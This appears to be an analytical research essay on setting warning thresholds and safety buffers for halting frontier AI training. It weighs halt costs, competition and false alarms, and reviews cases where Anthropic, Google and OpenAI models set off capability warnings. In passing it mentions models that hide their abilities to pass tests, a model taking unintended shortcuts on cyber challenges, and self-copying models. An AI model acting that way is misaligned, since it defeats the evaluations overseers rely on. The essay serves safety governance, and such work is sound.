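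The objection is therefore serious for a developer with few past forecast errors to work from. But that t-distribution also implies a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model will beat its forecast by 41 points, or about three years of progress at the pace of Anthropic's models up to early 2026. The largest surprise in the backtest on Epoch's index was about 10 points. A designer could reasonably cap the possible error between 10 and 41 points, much as Nordhaus uses ancient climate data to cap how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide can cause. The cap would be a judgement, and the designer should publish the reasons for it.

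A large L also falls once the developer has safeguards ready. If L is 1,000C without safeguards and 10C with them, alpha rises from 0.1% to 10% when they are ready. An enormous L is therefore a reason not to cross R without safeguards. It supports a permanent halt only if nobody can build safeguards that work, in which case a halt may well be right.

Delaying AI development can postpone medical advances and other benefits, and C should include those losses. Weitzman notes that proposed remedies for climate change, such as nuclear power and geoengineering, also have heavy tails, and the same could be true of a long pause in AI. If neither C nor L has an upper limit, C/L has no meaningful value and the rule gives no recommendation.

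A less careful competitor might also cross the line first. Let q be the chance that somebody crosses R unprepared if the developer continues, and r the chance if it halts. The developer should halt when:

(q − r) × L > C

Suppose q is 3% and L is 100C. With no competitors, r is zero and halting prevents an expected loss of 3C, so the developer should halt. If competitors raise r to 2.5%, halting prevents an expected loss of only 0.5C, so the developer should continue. If r is as high as q, no value of L justifies a unilateral halt.

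But every developer can make this argument about the others. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could each behave recklessly because they expect their competitors to do so. A developer that wants to continue also has an incentive to overestimate r. If competitors agreed to halt at the same threshold, r would fall for all of them, and the same L would justify a lower alpha and a wider buffer.

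## What does it cost to halt a training run?

Calculating the cost-loss ratio requires a figure for C, the cost of a halt. A halt can leave computers idle, delay revenue, make users wait for a better model, and let competitors catch up. The cost of idle computers is the easiest of these to estimate, but often not the largest.

### Idle computers

Suppose a developer trains on 100,000 processors, each of which would rent for $3 an hour. If it halts for 30 days and leaves them all idle, the cost is:

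100,000 × $3 × 24 × 30 = $216 million

The rental price is a fair measure of the cost of a halt, even for a developer that owns its processors. The developer has already paid for them, so a halt costs it what it could have earned by using them for something else.

Few developers would leave the processors idle. They can serve customers, run smaller experiments or train the safeguards the developer is waiting for. If this other work is worth 80% as much as the halted run, the cost falls to $43 million. A developer with more customers than it can serve might lose almost nothing.

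A halt also doesn't destroy the work already done. The training software regularly saves a checkpoint, which here means a copy of the partly trained model and everything needed to continue training it (the checkpoints in Anthropic's policy are capability levels). A developer that plans its halt can save first and lose no work. If it stops suddenly an hour after the last save, it has to repeat an hour of training, which costs $300,000 in this example.

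The run itself costs far more than that. A run of 10^26 operations would take about 29 days and cost $208 million on 100,000 processors that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A developer that abandoned the run halfway would lose $104 million, while one that halted at a checkpoint would keep that investment and pay only for the delay.

A saved training run loses value as methods improve. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a year. At that rate, a new run started 90 days later would need about 36% less computation. If the developer can't apply the new methods to the saved run, starting again takes less computation than finishing it after a halt of about 4.6 months for a run that is half complete, or about 15 months for one that is 90% complete. A halt of weeks would therefore only delay the developer,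 but a halt of a year could wipe out most of the value of an early-stage run.

### Revenue, benefits and lost ground

Customers can still buy the existing models during a halt, so the developer loses only the extra revenue that the new one would have brought in. Suppose a company earns $40 billion a year and its next model would add 10%. A 30-day delay costs about $329 million in revenue, or $164 million in profit if half of that revenue would have been spent on serving customers. If the processors are mostly busy with other work during the halt, this loss is larger than the cost of their idle time.

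Some of that money goes to competitors, whose customers get a good model anyway, so society loses much less than the company does. A developer that counts only its own losses therefore overestimates C. It also underestimates L, and both mistakes make its buffer too narrow.

Society loses out when a halt delays AI's benefits. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a halt delays every later model by a month, it may delay such cures by a month. If researchers keep working during the halt and later models arrive almost on time, the loss is much smaller.

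Anthropic accepted some of these costs in November 2026, when it postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. No safety incident prompted the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), and Anthropic will extend it if its safety and security work is not far enough along by then. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead.

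At the example's prices, six weeks of idle processors would cost $302 million. But Anthropic delayed a run that had not started, and forecast triggers have the advantage over measured ones that other work for the processors is easier to plan. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 people to alignment, security and safeguards, and it has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence of why they rose, but investors did not obviously react badly to the delay.

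### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a much stronger new model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. If the wait left 100,000 processors idle, it would cost $432 million to $648 million. But the rule would restrict only that use of the new model. The company could still sell it, and its researchers could keep using the previous one.

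The cost therefore depends on how much the new model would have sped up research. Suppose it makes research 20% faster than the previous model did. The company would then be 10 days behind after 60 days without it, and 15 days behind after 90. In cluster time, that delay is worth $72 million to $108 million. The Straits Times reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. At that rate, withdrawing all AI help for 60 days would set the company back about 30 days. Amodei's rule withdraws only the newest model, so the delay would be shorter.

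The delays accumulate because the wait applies to each new model. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) both estimated the total delay using models from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so their results are not independent.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
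|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 for Lifland) | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

Lifland calls the assumptions behind the longer wait generous, since it would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. In the same modelling, Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay pushes dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Research continued during the delay, which limited both what Anthropic lost and how far dangerous capabilities were pushed back. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and 126 days is about a third of a year.

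Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and may lengthen it. The Straits Times interprets the gap between this and the recommended 60 to 90 days as a sign of investor pressure. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the wait to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Anthropic used to allow about a month for a full assessment of a new model, so a 14-day wait could end before testing is finished.

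### The competition argument

A developer that halts alone bears all the losses from halting, but its halt achieves little if competitors would cross the red line unprepared anyway. A less careful company may also take the lead.

In 2023, Anthropic promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford to pause training or delay a model's release for a long time. Its partners would keep access to models that had already passed safety tests. The promise included no dollar amount or length of time. At the prices above, leaving 100,000 processors idle for six months would cost $1.3 billion. A company can save up for that, but its competitors could still catch up during the pause.

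In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced, and more careful ones could no longer do useful work on safety. It said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive made the same case to TIME, saying unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

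Anthropic also doubted that any company could meet the strictest requirements alone, citing a report by the research organization RAND that found security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a company has an incentive not to declare that it has crossed a threshold when the consequences are very costly. An expensive halt can therefore cause misses even when the buffer is wide enough.

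Anthropic still commits to delaying development if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if necessary to match its competitors' safety, provided they all have strong safety measures. In April 2026, it added to its policy that it would also "strongly consider pausing" in other cases.

The old commitment was never absolute, and its second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protections. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily think Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". Critics say that Anthropic's staff encouraged this belief. Oliver Habryka, quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka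 thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wants the company held accountable for breaking a promise.

The post's more important objection is that Anthropic's retreat will leave other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety. The competition argument assumes that competitors' behaviour is fixed. If they copy a leading company, its halt reduces the risk from their development as well as its own, and dropping its commitment to halt increases both. Williams and Freund make the related point that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and could have prompted collective action. They still came to view the change fairly favourably, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

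It is hard to say how strongly companies influence each other. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one, but a company gives up much less by publishing a policy than by halting a training run. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* argues that a long, enforced global pause could reduce risk significantly, but that a Western pause on large training runs would have more ambiguous effects if companies kept building new hardware. It still urges developers to plan for a pause and to be open about the possibility.

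The competition argument is much stronger against long halts than short ones. Anthropic's six-week delay in November suggests that a leading developer can sustain a short halt on its own, but it would probably lose its lead if it halted for a year. If most warnings lead to halts of days instead of months, a developer acting alone can maintain a fairly wide buffer.

### A cheap alarm and a stricter test

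A developer can shorten most halts by using two tests in sequence. The first is cheap to run and has a wide buffer, so it produces many warnings. Each warning halts training briefly while testers run the second, stricter test, and the full halt follows only if the model fails it.

The earlier example had three planned models, with forecasts of 88, 92 and 96, and a red line at 100. Three of its fifteen equally likely cases crossed the line. Suppose a full halt lasts 60 days and the stricter test makes no mistakes. The table shows the total days halted across all fifteen cases.

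| Stricter test | 10-point buffer | 15-point buffer | Extra days for the wider buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 900 | 300 |
| Takes 30 days | 480 | 630 | 150 |
| Takes 6 days | 240 | 270 | 30 |

With the six-day test, a 15-point buffer costs less than half as much as a 10-point buffer without a second test. The extra 5 points don't prevent any misses in this example, but they would protect against a surprise larger than any in the record.

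The cost-loss rule gives the best width for the first alarm. If the stricter test costs K and catches every crossing, it is worth running when the chance of crossing, q, satisfies:

q > K / (L − C)

If L is 100C, a developer with no second test should halt at a 1% chance of crossing. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 points, its buffer is 9.3 points. A 30-day test costs half as much as the full halt, which lowers the trigger to about 0.5% and widens the buffer to 10.3 points. A six-day test lowers the trigger to 0.1% and widens the buffer to 12.3 points.

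All of this depends on the stricter test being reliable, because a model that wrongly passes it will cross the red line. The next table keeps the 10-point buffer, the six-day test and a loss of 100C. It also includes a mixed design, in which the developer tests the model with a forecast of 92 but always imposes the full halt on the model with a forecast of 96.

| Crossings the stricter test catches | Full halt at every warning | Stricter test at every warning | Mixed design |
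|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10C | 4C | 6.5C |
| 98% | 10C | 9.9C | 8.5C |
| 90% | 10C | 33.7C | 16.4C |

A second test that misses one red-line crossing in ten is far worse than no second test. If the test catches 98% of crossings, the mixed design costs the least because it doesn't rely on the test for the riskiest model. A developer should therefore know how often its stricter test misses a dangerous ability before letting that test cancel a warning. This standard is hard to meet because a model that hides its abilities, or whose abilities are poorly elicited by testers, may pass both tests for the same reason.

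Speed is also hard to achieve. In biology, Anthropic has the cheap alarm but no stricter test that finishes before stronger models exist.

### Responses short of a halt

A developer can also reduce the cost of responding to a warning by preparing safeguards early. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, if the safeguards for the next level were already in place, the company only had to confirm that they were active before continuing training. A false alarm can then cost almost nothing, although the developer pays for safeguards it may not need yet.

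In 2024 Anthropic also softened its response to a model that could copy itself and survive without help. Reaching that threshold had automatically required stronger safeguards. Anthropic decided that the original level of ability didn't justify the full response, so it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that led to more testing and faster preparation.

In late 2026, it paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers (programs that detect dangerous requests) improved, which delays revenue but leaves researchers free to work. It also delayed the full internal deployment of one model, which slows research but doesn't affect existing sales. Neither measure would protect against theft of the model weights, so the least disruptive response is suitable only if it addresses the danger that triggered the warning.

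### Do false alarms weaken later responses?

A wide buffer also does harm if its false alarms lead people to stop taking warnings seriously. The best evidence on this comes from American tornado warnings, because about three quarters of them are false alarms.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas where different shares of tornado warnings were false alarms. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. Simmons and Sutter concluded that forecasters could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, because the extra false alarms would raise casualties about as much as the extra detections lowered them.

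*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to respond. But *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), based on four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, found that a county's actual share of false alarms did not predict whether residents would take protective action. People who believed that false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to act.

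Deaths are stronger evidence than survey answers, so the effect is probably real in some places. It is less clear how the false alarm rate would change people's behaviour, since both surveys found that their beliefs about false alarms did not match the actual rate in their county. Areas with many false alarms may also differ in ways that Simmons and Sutter could not measure.

Even a small drop in compliance after false alarms would matter for AI. In the fifteen cases, a 10-point buffer with no second test gives seven false alarms, which cost 7C, and three correct warnings. If the false alarms make executives 5% less likely to obey a correct warning, and L is 100C, the added expected loss is about 15C, roughly twice the direct cost. Executives may be more tempted than tornado survivors to dismiss the next warning, because taking shelter takes a few minutes while a halt can cost hundreds of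 millions of dollars.

Two-stage alarms produce more false alarms, and these are more visible because the stricter test soon reveals them. Weather forecasters give the two stages different names. A tornado "watch" means conditions could produce a tornado, while a "warning" means a tornado is imminent or already on the ground. A developer could describe its first alarm as a call for more testing and reserve the word "warning" for models that fail the stricter test.

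## What happened when warning thresholds were crossed, and how should buffers be revised?

Since May 2025, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each had a model that set off a warning, or that came close enough to a red line that the company could not rule out that the model had crossed it. None of them reported stopping a training run in response. They mostly released the model with extra safeguards, so any false alarms were much less disruptive than a halt would have been.

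| Model | Danger | False alarm or correct warning? | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Weapons | Undecidable | Released with stronger safeguards |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Cyberattacks | False alarm, in Google's judgement | Released with mitigations |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | Biological weapons | Undecidable | Released with stronger safeguards |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | Weapons | Probably a false alarm | Released with mitigations |
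| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) and 3.1 Pro (2026) | Cyberattacks | False alarms, in Google's judgement | Released with mitigations |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | Cyberattacks | Undecidable | Some access delayed |
| Anthropic's expected models (November 2026) | Faster AI research | Either correct or too late | None announced with the warning |

### Google's cyber alert

Google tests cyber ability with challenges in which a model must break into a simulated system and retrieve hidden text. Gemini 2.5 models solved six of the 12 hardest challenges, and Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold. Google then checked further and concluded that the model had not reached the red line.

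Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that the next-generation model, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 11 of the 12 challenges. It took unintended shortcuts on two of them, but Google's experts thought it could probably have solved those properly too. Google also tried 13 newer challenges that simulate whole attacks, and Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them from start to finish. Google therefore judged the model to be above the alert threshold and below the red line. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same result, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, and Google kept its mitigations active.

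If Google is right, these were false alarms, but a score of zero is weaker evidence than it seems. Even if the 13 challenges are a fair sample of real attacks, failing all of them only shows, with 95% confidence, that the model would solve at most 21% of similar ones. Like the UK AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range, the test also gives no credit for partly completed attacks, so the share of steps that Gemini 3 Pro completed would better indicate how far it is from the red line.

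The scores also depend on the number of attempts. Google counts a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds, and it makes between 10 and 200 attempts depending on the model and the challenge. A model that succeeds in 2% of attempts has an 18% chance of solving a challenge in 10 attempts and a 98% chance in 200. Making many attempts is a sensible precaution for a warning threshold, but a comparison between two models is fair only if both had the same number.

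Google's responses to these alerts were its mildest. It went further in September 2026, when it gave only restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon because of safety concerns.

### Google's weapons alert

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off the alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At first, Google could not rule out that the model had reached the red line. In such cases, Google includes a safety margin for the limits of its tests and applies mitigations as if the model might be over the line. After later analysis, Google concluded that Deep Think had not reached the red line.

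In September 2025, Google shifted the main focus of its framework from capability to the extra harm a model would be likely to cause in the real world. Two months later, Gemini 3 Pro did not set off the weapons alert, even though its scores had not fallen. It improved significantly on LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, with a notable gain over Deep Think on questions about cloning. It showed no significant change on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments.

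Google had some good reasons for its new judgement. Experts who tried to extract dangerous help from Gemini 3 Pro found that it mostly saved them time, and outside testers found that it sometimes hindered people with little technical training. Google also considered early results from a randomized laboratory trial in which novices worked with language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. This kind of evidence shows more directly than a multiple-choice score whether a model is near the red line.

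But Google changed the definition and the model at the same time. It published no result for Gemini 3 Pro under the old definition, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model would also have triggered the old alert. Because Google kept its weapons mitigations in place, the change had little immediate effect on safety.

### Precautionary safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without establishing that the model needed them. In one of its trials, participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and those who used the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic had ruled out the danger for earlier models but could not do so for Opus 4, so it released the model with filters for dangerous requests and stronger security against theft.

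OpenAI did much the same for ChatGPT agent in July 2025, treating the model as "High" in biology while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. About five months earlier, in February 2025, OpenAI had written that it expected its models to reach this level soon. In February 2026 it rated GPT-5.3-Codex "High" in cybersecurity as a precaution. It released the model to paying ChatGPT users immediately but at first held back full access for outside developers.

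Nobody can say whether these three warnings were correct. The companies put safeguards in place, so there is no record of what would have happened without them, and the long laboratory trial that Anthropic later supported gave ambiguous results. Anthropic was more definite about a later model, Claude Mythos 5, which it treated as able to help with known weapons. It judged that the model fell short of the line for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". This doesn't settle whether the Opus 4 warning was correct, but it suggests that the warning was at worst early.

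The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports an eleven-month gap in safeguards, which Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. Widening the buffer, by any amount, does not protect against this kind of failure, because safeguards help only while they are on.

### Anthropic's AI-research threshold

In November 2026, Anthropic decided that it had met its threshold for AI speeding up AI research. The threshold is met when capabilities are improving, or will improve, at twice the rate they would without significant help from AI. METR calls this an early warning threshold, but Anthropic has set no lower one, so it is the red line when sizing a buffer.

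The company's earlier judgements had been the opposite. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February conclusion about this risk. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models, and METR criticized the survey's sample size, questions and framing. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it described the model's research abilities as "on the expected trendline". It also judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the threshold.

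In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. Anthropic's statement was accurate, but nobody can measure the pace of progress well enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and Anthropic had no buffer to allow for that uncertainty.

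METR then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that scores on Anthropic's capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways to analyse the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

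The interval is enough to work out what a buffer would have done. Because it is lopsided, it makes sense to use the upper half, which on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.2. With a red line at 2 and a tolerated miss probability of 5%, the warning threshold is:

2 / exp(1.645 × 0.2) = 1.44

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists the public estimates that came before METR's. Anthropic put the speedup at 1.5 or more when it released Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks earlier, and later at about 1.7. The first estimate would already have crossed a warning threshold of 1.44, as would the private figure of 1.97 in August. That threshold covers only measurement error, so allowing for growth between reports would have lowered it further.

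Forecasts would have given no warning. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one.

Anthropic announced its decision in the paperwork for its share offer, and Zinner compares three versions of that paperwork. On October 26 Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it said that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

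The day before, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model with different safeguards. In the system card, which describes the model's safety tests, the company wrote that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold but that this assessment was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because this one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains of "being gaslit" about the card's threshold assessment.

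Whether the November warning came in time depends on when Anthropic's models crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that they had done so by July 15, although most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking that they had not. If the models had crossed by then, the warning was almost four months late and counts as a miss. METR considered the catastrophic risk from the July models low in either case.

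Outsiders can't resolve this, because METR had to leave out most of its best evidence at Anthropic's request. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the full report, concludes from the public version that Anthropic has already crossed the line. She also explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) why the acceleration could reinforce itself, which would make a late warning worse than under a steady trend.

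Anthropic did not announce a halt with its decision. Its policy calls for other measures at this threshold, such as recording all critical development activity and using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and models. Its six-week delay to pretraining later that month is the closest any of these companies came to halting a run.

### What a false alarm reveals about a threshold

Three false alarms in a row from the same threshold give a designer little reason to raise it. If the threshold, A, is set with an alpha of 5%, a model exactly at A has a 5% chance of crossing the red line, so 19 out of 20 warnings from such models should be false, and three false alarms in a row are likely. Even if one in five of the models that set off the alarm would cross, there would be a 51% chance of seeing no crossings in the first three.

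The test behind Google's cyber alert no longer distinguishes between models, since a score of 11 out of 12 leaves almost no room for improvement. The alert may well be too cautious, and this is a better argument for that than the number of false alarms, which doesn't establish it.

### How many forecasts does it take to test a buffer?

A developer can test the forecasts behind its buffer, even though it can't test its miss rate directly because few of its models come near a red line and it hopes none will cross one. Before training each model, it publishes an upper bound on capability that the model should have only a 5% chance of exceeding. After training, it checks whether the model exceeded that bound. Exceeding it, called a breach, is evidence that the buffer is too narrow, even if the model is far below the red line and the breach harms nobody.

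If the true chance of a breach is p, the chance of n forecasts in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 5%, the developer needs a run that would happen less than 5% of the time if p were 5%:

0.95ⁿ < 0.05

The smallest n that works is 59. Every breach makes the required record longer.

| Breaches so far | Forecasts needed to show a rate below 5% | Time at four models a year | Forecasts needed to show a rate below 1% |
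|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 15 years | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 23 years | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 31 years | 628 |

No company can wait that long. If five companies each forecast four models a year and pooled their forecasts, they could collect 59 in about three years. But the calculation assumes that breaches are independent, and a new training method that spreads through the industry could cause five breaches at once.

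Showing that a buffer is too narrow takes much less data. If the true breach rate were 5%, two or more breaches would occur in the first five forecasts only 2.3% of the time, so a developer that sees this should widen its buffer immediately. One breach is weaker evidence. The simple forecasts tested earlier on Epoch's index missed o1 by more than the 5% buffer, then stayed within it twice. Even a correct buffer would be breached at least once in three forecasts 14% of the time.

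If the true breach rate is 20%, four times what the designer intended, the developer still has a 17% chance of getting through its first eight models without a breach. Two years without a breach is therefore not a good reason to narrow a buffer.

### Adjusting the buffer automatically

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, give a rule for changing the width of a prediction interval after each observation. The forecaster keeps a working value of alpha and updates it as follows:

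αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − errₜ)

Here α is the target, αₜ is the working value for forecast number t, and errₜ is 1 if there was a breach and 0 otherwise. The step size, γ, controls how much αₜ changes after each forecast. A breach lowers αₜ and widens the next buffer, while a success raises αₜ slightly and narrows the buffer.

In this invented example, the target is 5%, γ is 0.05, and forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points. Each success adds 0.25 percentage points to the working alpha, and each breach subtracts 4.75 percentage points.

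| Point in the sequence | Working alpha | Buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 6.6 points |
| After eight successes | 7% | 5.9 points |
| After a breach on the ninth model | 2.25% | 8.0 points |
| After another breach on the tenth | −2.5% | Infinite |

A working alpha of zero or less means a warning before every model. Getting back above zero would then take 11 successes, or almost three years at four models a year. A smaller γ avoids such swings but reacts too slowly. With γ at 0.005, a value Gibbs and Candès use for stock market data, one breach at the start would widen the buffer only from 6.6 to 6.8 points.

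The attraction of the rule is that its guarantee holds however the pace of progress changes. Over T forecasts, the share of breaches differs from the target by at most:

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γ × T)

With the numbers in the example, this is 20/T. After 40 forecasts, or ten years, the rule guarantees only that the share of breaches is at most 55%. Reducing the difference to 5 percentage points takes 400 forecasts, or 100 years of quarterly models. The rule will usually do much better than this worst case, but a developer who counts on that is relying on luck or extra assumptions.

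Long-run coverage also gives no protection against the first catastrophic miss. Every success narrows the buffer, so it could be at its narrowest when a dangerous model arrives. One miss in 100 models meets a 5% target, even if that miss is a disaster that ends the sequence. The rule also responds the same way whether a model exceeds its bound by one point or by twenty.

The rule is more useful well away from the red line. If a developer applies it to forecasts of ordinary benchmarks, breaches are harmless and the buffer has time to adapt before any model is close to danger. The developer could also let the rule widen the buffer automatically but require a separate decision to narrow it. Even so, forecasts may be less accurate near the red line than they were at lower levels.

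### Should a threshold move after an alarm?

The best reason to move a threshold is that the test turned out to be too easy. Google's 12 older challenges each cover one part of an attack, such as writing code to exploit a known weakness. A model can solve nearly all of them and still be unable to carry out a whole attack. If Google had left the alert threshold where it was and halted work each time a model passed it, it would have halted several times when, judging by its harder test, it didn't need to.

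Threshold definitions can also improve. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, observes that by August 2026 Anthropic had replaced simple statements of its thresholds with more specific ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers changes to both the AI-research threshold and the novel-weapons threshold. More specific thresholds are easier for outsiders to check. Anthropic also declared the AI-research threshold met after revising it, which suggests that avoiding alarms was not its only aim.

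The argument against moving a threshold is that developers look for faults in a test mainly when they dislike the result. For example, on a test of running influence campaigns, a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 trained not to refuse requests scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated people as targets. Both objections are reasonable, but simulated targets would have been just as much of a problem if the score had been low, and a low score would probably have drawn less scrutiny.

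Repeated testing can clear a dangerous model by chance. Suppose a model has crossed the red line, and each follow-up test has an independent 10% chance of wrongly clearing it. A developer that can run up to five tests and stop at the first favourable result will wrongly clear the model 41% of the time. This can happen without any dishonesty, because each extra test can be justified on its own.

A company moving a threshold after an alarm proves little about whether the change was justified. That depends on whether the company would have made the same change without the alarm, which outsiders can judge only if it wrote down its reasons beforehand.

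### Revision rules fixed in advance

Google came close to good practice when it introduced harder cyber challenges. It expected its models to outgrow the older set, so it developed a new one with the same outside partner and ran both on Gemini 3 Pro, which shows how the two scales relate. But Google published no alert threshold for the new set, so the next decision will again depend on judgement made after the results are known. A better rule would keep the old threshold in force until the new set has a published threshold.

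A developer should also apply any new threshold only from the next model onwards, and leave unchanged the result for the model that set off the alarm. If it believes the alarm was false, it can say so and explain why it is continuing. For at least one more model, it should publish results under both the old and the new definitions. This would have answered the main question about Google's weapons alert with little extra work.

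The developer can correct for the habit of checking only unwelcome results by committing to recheck some models that stayed below the threshold. For every alarm it re-examines, it could put one of these models through the same extra tests. If the alarms keep turning out to be false and the tests keep finding no dangerous abilities in the models that passed, there is a fair case for a narrower buffer. Finding a dangerous ability in a model that had passed would be more important, because it would show that the threshold had missed it.

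Some revisions can be automatic. The Pacific groundfish council widens its buffer each year until scientists complete a new assessment. A developer could similarly widen its buffer for every quarter since its last full evaluation, and immediately after two breaches in five forecasts. Because these changes all add caution, they carry little risk of manipulation, but the developer needs an equally clear rule for reversing them, or the buffer will keep growing and people will eventually ignore it.

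For AI research, it may be better to base the warning on a quantity that changes earlier. In Cotra's simple model, doubling the overall pace of progress requires AI to make researchers about four to nine times as productive, because computing power also limits how fast they can work. A warning threshold at a twofold gain in productivity would therefore come well before the red line. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold, which would have set off such a warning long ago. But METR criticized this kind of self-report in May, so a developer would first need a better way to measure productivity, and should choose the method before seeing the result.
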